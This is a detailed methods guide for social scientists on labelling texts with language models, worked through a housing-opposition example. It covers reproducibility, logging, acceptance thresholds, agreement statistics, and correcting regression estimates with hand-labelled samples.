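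A one-word label offers fewer chances for this to happen. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) found that such numerical variation is negligible for tokens with probabilities near 0 or 1 and substantial between 0.2 and 0.8. If "yes" has a probability of 0.99 for an article, it will almost certainly come back every time, but a tiny shift can reverse the label when "yes" and "no" are nearly tied. The unstable labels will therefore mostly belong to borderline articles, which are also likely to be the ones people argue about.

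Models on hosted services seem to vary their outputs occasionally, even when the seed is fixed. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* reports that across thousands of fixed-seed requests to OpenAI's API, the outputs diverged at a small number of tokens. Baltes and colleagues add that some models pass each token through only a few specialised parts of the network, and small numerical differences can change which parts are used.

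A team running its own model can remove much of this variation by using 32-bit calculations, or software that gives the same result whatever the batch size. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* treats exact repetition as an engineering problem that can be solved with some loss of speed. A team using a hosted model has no such control and sometimes cannot even set the temperature. When Sharpton and colleagues tested their prompts on six models in June 2026, they used temperature zero where the model accepted it, but the reasoning models ran on settings fixed by their providers. Providers probably tune these settings for long chains of reasoning, where always taking the most likely token can lead to repetitive text and worse answers. In such cases the log should give the temperature as "fixed by provider", since an empty field would look like an oversight.

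### Repeating a run, a distribution or a finding

Exact repetition means that the same data, prompt and model give the same 20,000 labels. It is a good test of the team's script, and it is a realistic aim for a local model but mostly unachievable for a hosted one.

Timoneda and Vallejo Vera propose a different replication standard for language models. The original researchers run the same configuration several times and report the average result and its spread. A later team replicates the study if its results fall within margins fixed in advance, for instance two standard deviations of the original average. Timoneda and Vallejo Vera propose similar margins for the number of items whose label changes and for the regression coefficients.

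It is better to base the margin on the size of difference that would change the study's conclusion than on the two standard deviations in the example, which can be too strict or too loose. In three runs on political advertisements, the open-weight model Gemma 4 scored 0.5128, 0.5124 and 0.5144 on F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that penalises both false and missed labels. Two standard deviations either side of the average give a band of about 0.511 to 0.515, so a rerun scoring 0.509 would fail, although the difference is too small to matter. In one of the studies that Angermeir and colleagues reran, precision (the share of flagged items that were truly faulty) varied between 50% and 82% over 30 runs, so almost any new result would pass.

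Timoneda and Vallejo Vera point out that individual labels can also change between runs while the overall score stays stable. Two runs may make the same number of mistakes on different articles, and changing the labels of a few influential articles can change a regression coefficient. The housing team could draw 1,000 of its 20,000 articles at random, label them five times, and count the articles whose label changes at least once. This check needs no hand-labelling, but it doesn't measure accuracy, because a model can make the same mistake five times.

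Finally, the team can test whether the finding holds with another model by labeling the articles with a model from a different developer and rerunning the regression. The individual labels will differ, but the relationship between opposition and scheme size should be similar. If it isn't, the finding depends on the choice of model, and the comparison alone cannot show which model is right. Timoneda and Vallejo Vera use "robustness" for getting the same finding with a different model and "replicability" for recovering results with the same data and model. Some fields use "replicability" differently, so a team should state which kind of repetition it has tried.

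Researchers disagree about how worried they should be. Timoneda and Vallejo Vera discuss a 2024 study by Barrie, Palmer and Spirling, who repeated the same labelling tasks over several months. The models' labels varied enough to affect estimates and statistical significance. They also varied more than those of human crowd workers, except for a locally installed Llama model, which varied less. Timoneda and Vallejo Vera object that the study compared several models with a single pool of workers. Several pools might have disagreed more. This is a fair objection to the comparison with people, but it doesn't change the finding that the models' labels varied enough to affect results. The Llama result is more useful to a team choosing a model because it suggests that much of the variation comes from hosted services.

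### How much to log

Sharpton and colleagues consider logging every interaction neither practical nor necessary, but when a prompt systematically shapes the results, they regard it as part of the method and want it documented as carefully as any other analytical procedure. Researchers should publish the prompt's exact wording if readers cannot evaluate the work without it. For everything else, they ask researchers to report which models they used, for what purpose, how they checked the output, and where they applied their own judgement.

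The publisher Frontiers asks for more in its guidance page *Stay traceable*, which tells researchers to keep auditable records of all AI use, with prompts, model names, versions and dates. The page says a traceable process need not be exactly repeatable. It also provides prompts that ask the model to write the log entry itself at the end of a session. This is a bad way to keep a log, because the model's account of the session is also generated text and can leave out a request or give the wrong version. The same page warns that models progressively lose track of earlier instructions in long conversations. The software should save the actual exchange instead.

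Binkyte, Abuaddba and colleagues (2026), in *Inspectable AI for Science*, take a position in between. They would record interactions that materially influence the reported results and leave out passing or exploratory ones. They acknowledge that real use is often exploratory and hard to separate into these two groups. A researcher may ask a chatbot on Monday what might explain a pattern, without knowing that the answer will be built into the regression on Friday.

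A team can resolve much of the disagreement by treating keeping records and publishing them as separate decisions. Records take little storage. At about 5 kilobytes an article, the inputs for all 20,000 calls come to roughly 100 megabytes. Most of the burden is the time people spend copying chats into a log, describing them and removing names. The housing team's script already logs the labelling calls. For informal chats, the team can keep the history for the length of the project and move a conversation into the project records as soon as the analysis uses something from it.

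Privacy is a better reason to keep less, because a full log of interview transcripts is another copy to protect and eventually delete. If the consent form or the institution limits storage, that limit takes priority over keeping a complete log.

### Protecting sensitive text and packaging the records

A hash lets a team prove which text it used without publishing the text. SHA-256, a widely used method, turns a text of any length into a code of 64 characters. The same text always gives the same code, and changing one comma gives a completely different code. Recovering a long text from its code is not practical.

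The housing team may not have the right to republish the newspaper articles. It can publish each article's archive number and hash instead. Another researcher with access to the archive can then download the article, compute its hash and check that it matches the published one. The team should also publish the rules for preparing the text, because one extra space will change the hash.

For interviews, the team can replace names and places with marked placeholders and publish the hash of the original transcript with the edited version. An authorised auditor can then confirm that the original is the one the team used. Short texts need more protection because anyone can compute the hashes of "yes" and "no", or of every street name in a town, and compare them with the published hash. Adding a long key to the text before hashing prevents this, provided the team keeps the key secret.

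Binkyte and colleagues used hashes in this way in a demonstration of AI-assisted literature review. In the public version, they replaced the transcripts and times with hashes but left the settings and workflow visible. They also suggest different levels of access. A journal reviewer might receive a summary of the configuration and the hashes, while a trusted auditor might receive redacted logs. They warn that someone could alter a log to misrepresent how researchers used the model. A hash stored in the same folder as the log wouldn't reliably reveal the change, because whoever alters the log can also replace the hash. The team should therefore deposit the hash with an outside archive on the day the run ends. The hash can then show that the file has not changed since that day, but not that the log was complete.

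A provenance package collects these records and describes how they are related. Binkyte and colleagues use RO-Crate, an existing format in which an ordinary folder includes a machine-readable list of its files, their authors and how the files are connected. The housing package would contain the codebook, all versions of the prompt, the scripts with their library versions, the run log, the raw and parsed outputs, and the reference labels.

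Binkyte and colleagues also put a one-page card at the front with the model, its settings, the intended use and the human checks. Their sample card describes the model only as a Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, reached through an "OpenAI-compatible API". It omits the exact version and the provider, so it would not meet Baltes and colleagues' requirements. Angermeir and colleagues found that half of the papers with a conference badge for reusable materials no longer met the badge's requirements a year later. A colleague outside the project should try to run the package on a clean computer before the team publishes it.

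### When the model changes or disappears

Using a dated version protects the team from silent updates in principle. OpenAI promises not to make changes that affect such a version's outputs, but Angermeir and colleagues note that nobody has shown how well it keeps that promise. The housing team can check by sending the model the same 100 development articles at the start of each day's run. A few changed labels may be ordinary variation, but a sudden jump is a reason to stop and investigate, especially if the fingerprint is also new.

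A model's retirement is harder to deal with. Suppose the provider announces that it will withdraw the housing team's model in two months and offers a newer version. While both are available, the team runs the new version on the 500 held-out articles with the same prompt. The old version labelled 450 articles correctly (90.0%) and the new one 458 (91.6%).

| | New version correct | New version wrong |
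|---|---|---|
| **Old version correct** | 438 | 12 |
| **Old version wrong** | 20 | 30 |

The new version corrected 20 labels and got 12 wrong that had been right. McNemar's test, which Baltes and colleagues list among the suitable tests for yes-or-no outcomes, uses only these 32 articles:

χ² = (20 − 12)² / (20 + 12) = 64 / 32 = 2.0

The p-value is about 0.16, meaning that if corrections and new errors were equally likely, a split at least this uneven would occur about 16% of the time. An exact calculation, which is safer with so few changes, gives about 22%. Both are above the usual 5% threshold, so the team has not shown that the new version is more accurate.

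The team has not shown that the versions are equally accurate either. The difference is 1.6 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from about −0.6 to 3.8, so the new version could be slightly less accurate or clearly more accurate. To claim equivalence, the team would have to decide in advance how large a difference it could ignore, say 2 points in either direction, and show that the whole interval lies within that range. Equivalence tests usually use a 90% interval, which here runs from about −0.3 to 3.5 and still extends past 2. The team can say with some confidence that the new version is no more than 2 points less accurate, which may be enough if it plans to relabel everything.

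Accuracy can also stay the same while many labels change. McNemar's test compares the number of corrections with the number of new errors, so 30 of each would give a statistic of zero even though 60 labels had changed. In the housing test, 32 of 500 labels changed (6.4%). At that rate, about 1,280 labels would change across all 20,000 articles, with a plausible range of roughly 900 to 1,800.

Those changes can create a false trend. Suppose the team worked through the articles in order of publication, using the old version for those up to 2020 and the new version for the rest. Suppose also that 24 of the 32 changes in the test went from "yes" to "no" and 8 went the other way. The new version would then record opposition in 16 fewer articles out of 500, a fall of 3.2 percentage points. A graph of opposition over time would drop by about that much in 2021 even if the newspapers had not changed,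 and even if the new version is more accurate, as it may well be.

The simplest solution is to finish all the labelling with the old version before it becomes unavailable. If there is not enough time, the team should put the new version through the verification gate and, once it passes, relabel everything with it. If the team rewrites the prompt after looking at errors on the 500 held-out articles, it will need new held-out articles for the test.

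A simple precaution is to send the articles in random order from the start. If the model is then withdrawn halfway through, each version will have labelled a random half of the articles from every year, so the switch cannot be mistaken for a change in the newspapers. This doesn't work for a project that receives new articles every month, which should instead label at least one full year with both versions, report the size of the jump between them, and avoid plotting their results as one continuous line.

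## Setting acceptance thresholds for labels

A run log records which configuration produced a label, but the housing team still has to decide whether the labels are good enough to use. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025) note in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* that researchers lack established criteria for turning a score into a yes-or-no decision. The team therefore has to work out its own acceptance threshold for its preregistered plan.

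The labelling gate has six steps:

1. Write the codebook.
2. Have two coders label articles without seeing any model output.
3. Develop the prompt on the 200 development articles.
4. Fix the threshold.
5. Run the final configuration once on the 500 held-out articles.
6. Accept, restrict or reject the labels.

### Writing the codebook and labelling blind

Coders who work together learn conventions that are not in the written codebook. Tai and Li (2026), in *When F1 Is Not Enough*, give an example from a study of how politicians claim credit after European summits. After several rounds of training, the original coders reached a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.78 (a measure of agreement beyond chance, where 1 is perfect). Independent coders who had only the published codebook reached about 0.43. A language model also has only the written codebook to work from. The housing team could therefore ask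 a colleague who missed the meetings to label 30 development articles from the codebook alone. If the colleague repeatedly disagrees with the coders on the same kind of article, the codebook probably lacks a rule for it.

The two coders then work separately, without seeing the model's labels. A coder who sees the model's "yes" on a borderline article may go along with it, which would make the model look more accurate than it is. The coders settle their disagreements by discussion, still without the model's output, to produce the reference labels. They should wait to label the 500 held-out articles until the codebook has stopped changing. Otherwise the reference labels will follow older rules than the model does.

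### Auditing the codebook on the development articles

When the model and the coders disagree on a development article, the model may have failed to apply a clear rule, the codebook may lack a rule for the case, or the coders may have made a mistake. Tai and Li designed an audit to find the cause before the full labelling run.

For each category, the audit measures precision, the share of the model's labels in that category that are right, and recall, the share of the category's items that the model finds. F1 combines the two. The researchers run the model on a development sample and look for a category with a clearly lower F1 than the rest, or with a large gap between precision and recall. They count how often the model confuses that category with each of the others. For each common confusion, they read five to ten of the mislabeled documents alongside the codebook and decide on the cause.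 They rewrite a rule only if the same flaw in its wording explains most of those errors. If the fix would require a new decision about the concept, they record the problem and leave the codebook unchanged. Finally, they run the old and new codebooks on held-out documents with the same model and settings.

Tai and Li tried this on two published codebooks with the open-weight model Llama 3.3. One codebook sorts news reports of political violence in Pakistan into 12 types. They used 573 reports for development and 1,045 for the final test. The weakest category was "other", which the codebook defined mainly as whatever did not fit elsewhere. The rule for assassinations also covered any body found with bullet wounds, even if nothing suggested that the killers had singled out the victim. After Tai and Li rewrote both entries, F1 for "other" rose from 0.43 to 0.54 on the held-out reports, with a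 95% interval for the gain of 0.03 to 0.19. They did not change the entry for another weak category, government attacks on civilians. Near-identical reports of troops destroying suspected militants' houses had different reference labels, which rewording the entry would not have fixed.

The other codebook, on credit claims, had 172 statements for development and 321 for testing. Under one of its rules, statements that Europe "must" or "should" act were purely descriptive, while another rule allowed them to be coded as claiming credit. Removing the conflict raised F1 from 0.59 to 0.65 for statements that share credit and lowered it by about 0.02 for descriptive ones.

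These gains are modest and depend partly on the model. The changes to the violence codebook also helped Gemma 4, but the change to the credit codebook did not produce the same gains for Gemma on held-out statements. A further revision written for Gemma raised its F1 for shared credit by 0.044 and lowered Llama's by 0.029. A team that changes its model should therefore test the codebook again. Tai and Li also warn that a higher F1 only means the model reproduces the reference labels better. The new wording may still describe the concept badly, and they suggest having people apply both versions to check.

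Most projects can manage the audit because it involves reading only a handful of documents. Suppose the housing team reads ten development articles that the model wrongly labelled "yes", and eight of them merely quote objectors. If the codebook already excludes such articles, the team should work on the prompt. If it doesn't, the team writes the rule and the coders check their own labels against it.

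### Choosing thresholds from the cost of each error

Comparing a yes-or-no label with its reference label has four possible results. In the housing study, a true positive (TP) is an opposing article that the model labels "yes", and a false positive (FP) is any other article that it labels "yes". A false negative (FN) is an opposing article that it labels "no", and a true negative (TN) is a correct "no". The usual measures are:

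accuracy = (TP + TN) / (TP + FP + FN + TN)

precision = TP / (TP + FP)

recall = TP / (TP + FN)

Accuracy gives a missed article (a false negative) the same weight as a false alarm (a false positive), which suits few studies. Zupic advises researchers to favour precision when false positives would cause serious problems and recall when false negatives would.

The housing team wants to describe the arguments against new construction. If the model wrongly labels an article "yes", the project lead will open it, notice the error and lose two minutes, but nobody may ever open an article wrongly labeled "no". At a recall of 85%, the model has a 15% chance of missing an argument that appears in only one opposing article. If the argument appears in three, the chance of missing all of them is 0.15³, or about 0.3%. (The real figure will be higher if the three articles use the same unusual wording,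 since the model may then miss them together.) The team accepts this risk and requires a recall of at least 85%. It requires a precision of only 65%, so up to 35 of every 100 articles labeled "yes" may waste the project lead's time.

Other labels on the same articles would need other thresholds:

| Label | More costly error | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Opposes new construction | A missed article, because nobody reads it again | Recall 85%, precision 65% |
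| Accuses a named person of corruption | A false accusation in the team's data | Precision 95%, and a person reads every "yes" |
| Reports a court challenge (about 2% of articles) | A missed case, because there are so few | Recall 80%, tested on a specially drawn sample |

These thresholds are judgements, and another team could defend different ones. Writing down the reasoning at least lets readers see how much error the team was willing to accept.

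### Testing once on the 500 held-out articles

The team runs its final configuration on the held-out articles and gets this result:

| | Model "yes" | Model "no" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Coders "yes"** | 115 | 15 | 130 |
| **Coders "no"** | 35 | 335 | 370 |
| **Total** | 150 | 350 | 500 |

Accuracy is 450/500, or 90%. Precision is 115/150, or 76.7%, and recall is 115/130, or 88.5%. Both are above their thresholds, but another random 500 articles would have given somewhat different figures. The Wilson interval shows how uncertain such a proportion is:

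[p + z²/2n ± z √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

For recall, p is 0.885 and n is 130, because recall is calculated only from the opposing articles. With z = 1.96 for 95% confidence, the interval is 81.8% to 92.9%, so the estimate meets the 85% threshold but the lower bound does not. For precision, the interval is 69.3% to 82.7%, which is entirely above the 65% threshold.

The team has to decide in advance whether the estimate or the lower bound must meet the threshold, and the lower bound is the better choice for accepting labels without conditions. If the team used the estimate, a model with a true recall of only 82% would still pass nearly one time in five. Using the lower bound makes such a pass very unlikely, but the threshold is then hard to meet with a small sample. With 130 opposing articles, the model would have to find at least 119, and a model with a true recall of 90% would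 fail about two times in three. To give that model a four-in-five chance of passing, the team would need about 360 opposing articles, which means labelling roughly 1,400 articles in all. The team should check before the test whether it can label that many.

The estimate is still useful for separating labels with some use from labels with none. The housing team's plan could read:

| Result | Decision |
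|---|---|
| Both lower bounds reach their thresholds | Accept |
| Both estimates reach their thresholds, but a lower bound does not | Restrict to uses named in the plan |
| An estimate misses its threshold | Reject |

Under this plan, the housing labels are restricted. The team may use them to estimate the overall share of opposition and to run the regression, provided it corrects the results with hand-labelled articles. It would need this correction even if the labels had met every threshold, because such labels can still bias an estimate. The team may not assume that articles labelled "no" contain no arguments against construction, so someone has to read a sample of them.

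A model that gets several attempts will pass more easily than the threshold suggests. This can happen when a model narrowly misses the threshold and the team labels another 200 articles to see whether the lower bound rises above 85%. A second test is acceptable if the plan provides for it, or if the team draws a new sample, fixes its size beforehand and reports both results.

The coders may also want to recheck the 50 articles on which the model disagreed with them, since some of the mistakes may well be theirs. Zupic points out that once a model matches or exceeds the people who made the reference labels, it no longer makes sense to measure how far it departs from those labels. But if the coders recheck only the disagreements, the model's score can only rise, because nobody looks for articles where the model and the coders made the same mistake. They should mix the 50 disagreements with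 at least as many randomly chosen articles on which they and the model agreed, and relabel them all without knowing which were disagreements.

### Why a fixed kappa cut-off is a poor rule

Many researchers judge labels by Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond what chance would produce:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed agreement, the same number as accuracy. The expected agreement, pₑ, is what two labellers would reach if each kept their own share of "yes" labels but assigned them at random. The housing model said "yes" to 30% of the articles and the coders to 26%, so:

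pₑ = 0.30 × 0.26 + 0.70 × 0.74 = 0.596

κ = (0.900 − 0.596) / (1 − 0.596) ≈ 0.75

Researchers often accept labels once kappa passes a fixed threshold, such as 0.70. The table compares the housing result with two variations. In the first, a model finds fewer of the articles that oppose construction but also produces fewer false positives. The second, in the last column, keeps the housing model's error rates but reduces the share of articles that oppose construction from 26% to 2%.

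| | Housing model | Model with 15 false positives and 35 false negatives | Housing model's error rates, 2% opposing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 90.0% | 90.0% | 90.5% |
| Precision | 76.7% | 86.4% | 16.0% |
| Recall | 88.5% | 73.1% | 88.5% |
| Kappa | 0.75 | 0.73 | 0.25 |

Both models have similar kappas and would pass a cut-off of 0.70 at 26%, but across all 20,000 articles the housing model would miss about 600 opposing articles and the other model about 1,400. If the team counts a missed article as five times as bad as a false alarm, the housing model's errors on the 500 articles total 35 + 5 × 15 = 110 points and the other model's total 15 + 5 × 35 = 190.

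The same cut-off would reject the labels in the last column, even though the model makes mistakes at the same rates as before. The low kappa reflects a real weakness, since five out of six "yes" labels are wrong. The labels would be terrible for counting opposing articles but quite good for finding them, because people would read about 2,200 articles instead of 20,000 and still see 88% of the opposing ones.

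Kappa also has a margin of error, here roughly 0.69 to 0.82, so it is uncertain whether the true value meets the 0.70 threshold. Kappa is more useful for comparing labellers on the same articles, because the share of opposing articles is then the same for everyone.

### Comparing the model with human coders

Suppose the two housing coders agreed on 460 of the 500 articles before discussing them, which gives a kappa of 0.79. The model's 0.75 is not quite comparable, because it was measured against labels the coders had already discussed, while the coders' figure includes each person's slips. The team should also compare the model with each coder's original labels. If the coders had reached only 0.50, the team would need to fix the codebook before it could say much about the model.

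Calderon and colleagues turn this kind of comparison into a formal decision, the alternative annotator test. It needs at least three human coders and between 50 and 100 items. The researchers set aside one coder at a time and ask who agrees better with the remaining coders on each item, the model or the coder they set aside. This gives two proportions for coder j:

ρⱼᶠ = share of items on which the model does at least as well as the coder

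ρⱼʰ = share of items on which the coder does at least as well as the model

Ties count towards both. The model beats coder j if a statistical test supports

ρⱼᶠ > ρⱼʰ − ε

where ε is an allowance for the model's lower cost. After a correction for running several tests, the model may replace human coders if it beats at least half of them.

The allowance can decide the outcome. Suppose three coders and a model label 100 articles. Coder A agrees better with the other two coders on 6 articles, the model does on 5, and they tie on 89. The model therefore does at least as well as coder A on a proportion of 0.94 of the articles, and coder A does at least as well as the model on 0.95. With an allowance of 0.10, the test statistic is (0.01 − 0.10) / (0.333/√100), or about −2.7. The p-value is about 0.004, so the model beats coder A despite doing slightly worse. Without an allowance, the model would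 lose because it would have to do significantly better than coder A. A team that uses this test has to set the allowance beforehand, as it would any other threshold.

Calderon and colleagues tried six models and four ways of prompting on ten datasets, and on nine of them at least one combination passed. This is encouraging for a team that can try many combinations, but it is weaker evidence that any single combination will pass. *AltRA-Test* (2026) offers a version of the test for projects in which different people labelled different items. It builds many small panels of human labels, replaces one label in each with the model's, and checks that agreement within the panels does not fall by more than a set margin. About 100 items are often enough. Models passed in about half of the setups that used real data, and the result depended mainly on the task.

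The housing team has only two coders, so it can't run the original test. Even with more coders, the team would not want to rely on that test alone, because it counts all disagreements equally. If a label applies to 2 of 100 articles, three coders agree on every article, and a model always answers "no", the model ties with every coder on 98 articles and loses on 2. With an allowance of 0.10, it beats all three coders without finding a single case. Calderon and colleagues propose a modification for unbalanced labels, and a team with a rare label should use it or test recall separately.

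### Testing rare labels

About 400 of the 20,000 housing articles might report a court challenge. A random sample of 500 would contain about ten of them. If the model found nine, its recall would be 90%, but the interval would run from 60% to 98%, which is too wide to tell the team much. Accuracy wouldn't help either, since a model that labeled every article "no" would be 98% accurate.

The team can get more cases by sampling more heavily where it expects them. Suppose 1,000 articles contain words such as "court" or "judge", and these include about 360 of the 400 challenges. The team draws 250 articles at random from these 1,000 and another 250 from the remaining 19,000. The first batch will contain about 90 challenges, which is plenty. But each article in the first batch stands for four articles, while each one in the second stands for 76.

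These weights can change the result substantially. If the model finds 85 of the 90 challenges and the other batch contains none, the estimated recall is 340/360, or 94%. If the other batch contains one challenge that the model missed, the estimate falls to 340/436, or 78%, which is below the label's 80% threshold. The team could label many more articles that lack the keywords, or limit its claim to articles that contain them and say so in the paper.

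Precision needs the same weighting. Tai and Li aimed for about 100 held-out documents in each category, though one category had only 21 available. That design is sensible for comparing two codebooks, but rare categories make up a much larger share of such a sample than of the full collection. With the housing model's error rates, precision would be about 90% in a sample where half the articles were positive and 16% in a collection where 2% were.

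### Two reviews that checked their screening

Researchers who use a model to screen search results for a literature review face the same problem, because most of the results are irrelevant. *Beyond Passing Tests* (Kadam, 2026) reviews techniques for improving code written by language models. For this review, Claude Opus 5.5 screened 6,942 titles and abstracts with a single fixed prompt. To favour recall, Kadam had the model keep any record whose relevance was unclear, and 1,242 records advanced to the next stage.

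To measure the errors, an engineer who was not an author recoded random samples without seeing the model's decisions:

| Stage | Sample | Agreement with the model | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Titles and abstracts | 322 records | 91.4% | 0.78 |
| Full texts | 186 decisions | 80.1% | 0.69 |
| Extracted data | 139 rows from 124 studies | 85.6% of fields | Not given |

The engineer included 53 of the 322 titles and abstracts, and the model had excluded 2 of these, a loss of 3.8% (95% Wilson interval 1.0% to 12.8%). In a search with 1,000 relevant records, the model might therefore lose anywhere from 10 to 128. The interval is wide because only the 53 relevant records could have been wrongly excluded. If the loss stayed at 3.8%, Kadam would have needed about 1,200 relevant records to bring the upper limit below 5%, nearly as many as the model forwarded in total.

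Kadam also reviewed the model's decisions and overturned far fewer than the engineer disagreed with. Kadam changed no title and abstract decisions and no full-text exclusions, and found that 11 of 644 inclusions breached the criteria. The engineer, working blind, disagreed with about one in five full-text decisions. Kadam may have known the criteria better, but people also tend to accept a decision that is already in front of them, so the blind sample is the better measure of error. The engineer disagreed with 20.9% of the model's entries on whether a technique had helped or harmed, and Kadam recalculated the main finding with that error rate. The share of entries reporting an improvement was 76%, but the recalculation showed that it could lie anywhere between 55% and 82%.

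Zhang and Chang (2026), in *Component Replacement in LLM Agents*, report similar-looking agreement figures that are much harder to interpret. Two model-assisted coding streams extracted the same four facts from 208 of the 348 studies in their review. The streams agreed on the type of evidence in 83% of those studies, with a kappa of 0.67. But one stream used an early prompt for its first 100 studies and a revised prompt for the other 108, and Zhang and Chang could not fully establish which version the other stream used. Kappa was 0.65 in the earlier batch and 0.68 in the later one, and agreement on the other three facts was also higher in the later batch. The revised prompt may have helped, or the later studies may have been easier. The pooled 0.67 does not describe any configuration another team could use, and because models produced both sets of answers, it does not measure how often they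 were right. Zhang and Chang disclose all this, and they resolved disputed entries separately. A run log with the prompt version in every entry would have shown which prompt the other stream used.

Their screening check is also weaker than it looks. A model read 596 abstracts from one database and proposed 305, of which they kept 65. They then rechecked 50 random records that had not been selected and found none that belonged in the review. That result is compatible with up to about 7% of the unselected records being eligible. If the 50 came from the 291 abstracts the model had not proposed, the model could have missed about 20 eligible studies while finding 65. Recall could then be as low as 76%, whereas Kadam's two known mistakes put the lower limit at 87%.

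## Testing whether accepted labels support the study's conclusions

Under its plan, the housing team can use the labels only if it corrects its results. The 10% of labels that are wrong may distort the comparison between large and small schemes, depending on which articles they fall in.

### When errors are related to the variables being studied

Suppose half of the 500 held-out articles are about large schemes and half about small ones. The team splits its test results accordingly:

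| | Large schemes | Small schemes |
|---|---|---|
| Articles | 250 | 250 |
| Coders "yes" | 65 (26%) | 65 (26%) |
| Model "yes" | 90 (36%) | 60 (24%) |
| False positives | 30 | 5 |
| False negatives | 5 | 10 |
| Accuracy | 86% | 94% |

The coders found opposition equally common in both groups, but the model's labels show a gap of 12 percentage points. The gap arises because most of the false positives are articles about large schemes, which quote more objectors. If the same pattern holds across all 20,000 articles, the team will report that gap with a 95% interval of only about 1.3 points either side. Adding more articles would narrow the interval without correcting the error.

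Errors that are equally common in both groups shrink a true difference instead. If, in both groups, the model found 88.5% of opposing articles and wrongly labelled 9.5% of the others "yes", the measured difference would be 0.885 − 0.095 = 0.79 times the true one, so a real gap of 10 points would appear as 7.9.

*Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference* (Egami, Hinck and colleagues, 2023) reports a simulation in which labels with 90% accuracy produced 95% confidence intervals that contained the true regression coefficient only 40% of the time.

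### How often model labels lead to a wrong conclusion

The 31% error rate that Messing cites comes from *Large Language Model Hacking* (Baumann, Röttger and colleagues, 2025), which measured the problem on real data, using 37 labelling tasks from 21 social science datasets. Eighteen models, from very small ones to GPT-4o, did these tasks with five to seven prompts each and produced 13 million labels.

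Baumann and colleagues then wrote 2,361 hypotheses, each comparing two groups of texts. For example, one hypothesis was that Conservative manifestos contain more right-wing economic statements than Labour ones. They tested each hypothesis with the human labels and again with the labels from each configuration, which took 1.4 million regressions. They counted a conclusion as wrong if the model labels showed a significant difference that the human labels did not, did not show one that the human labels did, or showed one in the opposite direction.

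GPT-4o did best overall. Its labels produced a false positive for 26.3% of the hypotheses where the human labels showed no difference. Where the human labels did show one, GPT-4o's labels missed it 31.7% of the time and reversed it 4.3% of the time. The headline figure is the average of the two groups:

(26.3 + 31.7 + 4.3) / 2 ≈ 31%

The rate gives equal weight to hypotheses with and without a real difference, however many there are of each. The smallest models had a rate of about 50%, hardly better than the 53% that Baumann and colleagues got by assigning labels at random. Even when GPT-4o's labels led to the right conclusion about a difference, the estimate of its size was off by 40% on average.

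The risk of a wrong conclusion varied by task, from 5% for detecting humour to over 65% for some models on political ideology. Higher accuracy generally reduced the risk, but some configurations with an F1 of 0.93 still led to wrong conclusions half the time. High agreement between human coders did not predict a low risk. Passing the alternative annotator test did not guarantee a low risk either, so a team that approves its labels with that test still has to check their effect on the regression.

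The most useful warning sign was a p-value close to 0.05, where error rates approached 70%. Prompt choices accounted for less than 1% of the variation that Baumann and colleagues could explain. This is weaker evidence against careful prompting than it sounds, because their analysis explained only 15% of the total variation and held accuracy constant. If a prompt improved the labels, the analysis would count that benefit under accuracy rather than prompt choice.

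The 31% also has limitations. Baumann and colleagues treated the human labels as correct and removed texts on which the human coders disagreed, which may have made the tasks easier than real ones. They also counted a change in p-value from 0.04 to 0.06 as a wrong conclusion, although the two results are almost the same. However, they report that the estimates remained largely stable when they allowed for uncertainty in the human results. The larger problem is that GPT-4o is well behind current models.

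### Accidental errors and deliberate selection

The 31% is the risk for an honest researcher who picks one reasonable configuration. Baumann and colleagues call any wrong conclusion caused by the choice of configuration "LLM hacking", which is a confusing term because it covers both bad luck and cheating.

They measured what a dishonest researcher could do by counting the hypotheses for which at least one combination of model and prompt gave a particular wrong answer. The researcher could get a false positive for 94.4% of the hypotheses without a real difference, or 69.7% using only the seven best models. The researcher could also hide real differences in 98.1% of cases and reverse them in 68.3%. These figures take the worst of roughly 100 combinations per task, so they show what is possible, not how often researchers do it.

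Two honest teams can also reach quite different results if they use different models. *Benchmark Illusion* (2026) reanalyses an experiment on argumentative writing in science, using eight models to score the texts. The estimated effect of the treatment was 0.11 with one model's scores and 0.22 with another's. A team using only one of these models would not have known that the other would halve or double its estimate.

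The closest test with 2026 models is in *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (Thomas, Gligorić and Shah, 2026), which covers deliberate selection and does not update the 31%. Thomas and colleagues ran 20 models, up to Claude Opus 4.8, in 11 configurations on two tasks with no true effect. In one, the models looked for AI-written text in 100 peer reviews from 2020, before AI writing tools were widely available. In the other, they judged which of two consecutive days in a food diary had fewer calories, which should be the second day half the time.

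A configuration counted as "hacked" if it labelled at least 3% of the reviews as AI-written, or chose the second day at least 53% of the time. About 73% of the configurations that counted as hacked with one model did not with the next model released. Thomas and colleagues therefore propose that researchers preregister a configuration and run it on the first suitable model released afterwards. The average wait in their data would have been about two weeks.

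The calorie result is less impressive than it looks. A model guessing at random would choose the second day in at least 53 of 100 pairs about 31% of the time, so about 69% of such "hacks" would disappear on the next model by chance. A conventional significance test would have required at least 59 of 100 pairs, which only one model reached. The protocol still protects against researchers who pick out lucky results, but it offers less protection against a bias that successive models share, such as a tendency to mistake the views of quoted objectors for the newspaper's own.

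On the peer reviews, only one of the six models released after the preregistration reached 3%. This is encouraging about newer models, but recognising human-written reviews may be much easier than judging political ideology.

### Correcting an estimate with hand-labelled articles

A design-based correction uses a random hand-labelled sample to measure the model's errors and remove their average effect from the estimate. Each article gets a corrected label:

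corrected label = Ŷ + (R/π)(Y − Ŷ)

Ŷ is the model's label (1 for "yes", 0 for "no") and Y is the human label. R is 1 if the coders labelled the article and 0 if they did not, and π is the probability that the article was drawn for the hand-labelled sample. The housing team drew 500 of 20,000 articles, so π is 1/40 and each hand-labelled article represents 40 articles in the full set.

| Article | Ŷ | Y | Corrected label |
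|---|---|---|---|
| Outside the sample, model "yes" | 1 | Unknown | 1 |
| In the sample, model right | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| In the sample, false positive | 1 | 0 | 1 + 40 × (0 − 1) = −39 |
| In the sample, false negative | 0 | 1 | 0 + 40 × (1 − 0) = 40 |

A label of −39 is meaningless for a single article, but the average is sound. Take any article that the model wrongly labels "yes". It has a 1 in 40 chance of entering the sample and getting −39, and a 39 in 40 chance of staying outside and keeping its 1:

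(1/40) × (−39) + (39/40) × 1 = 0

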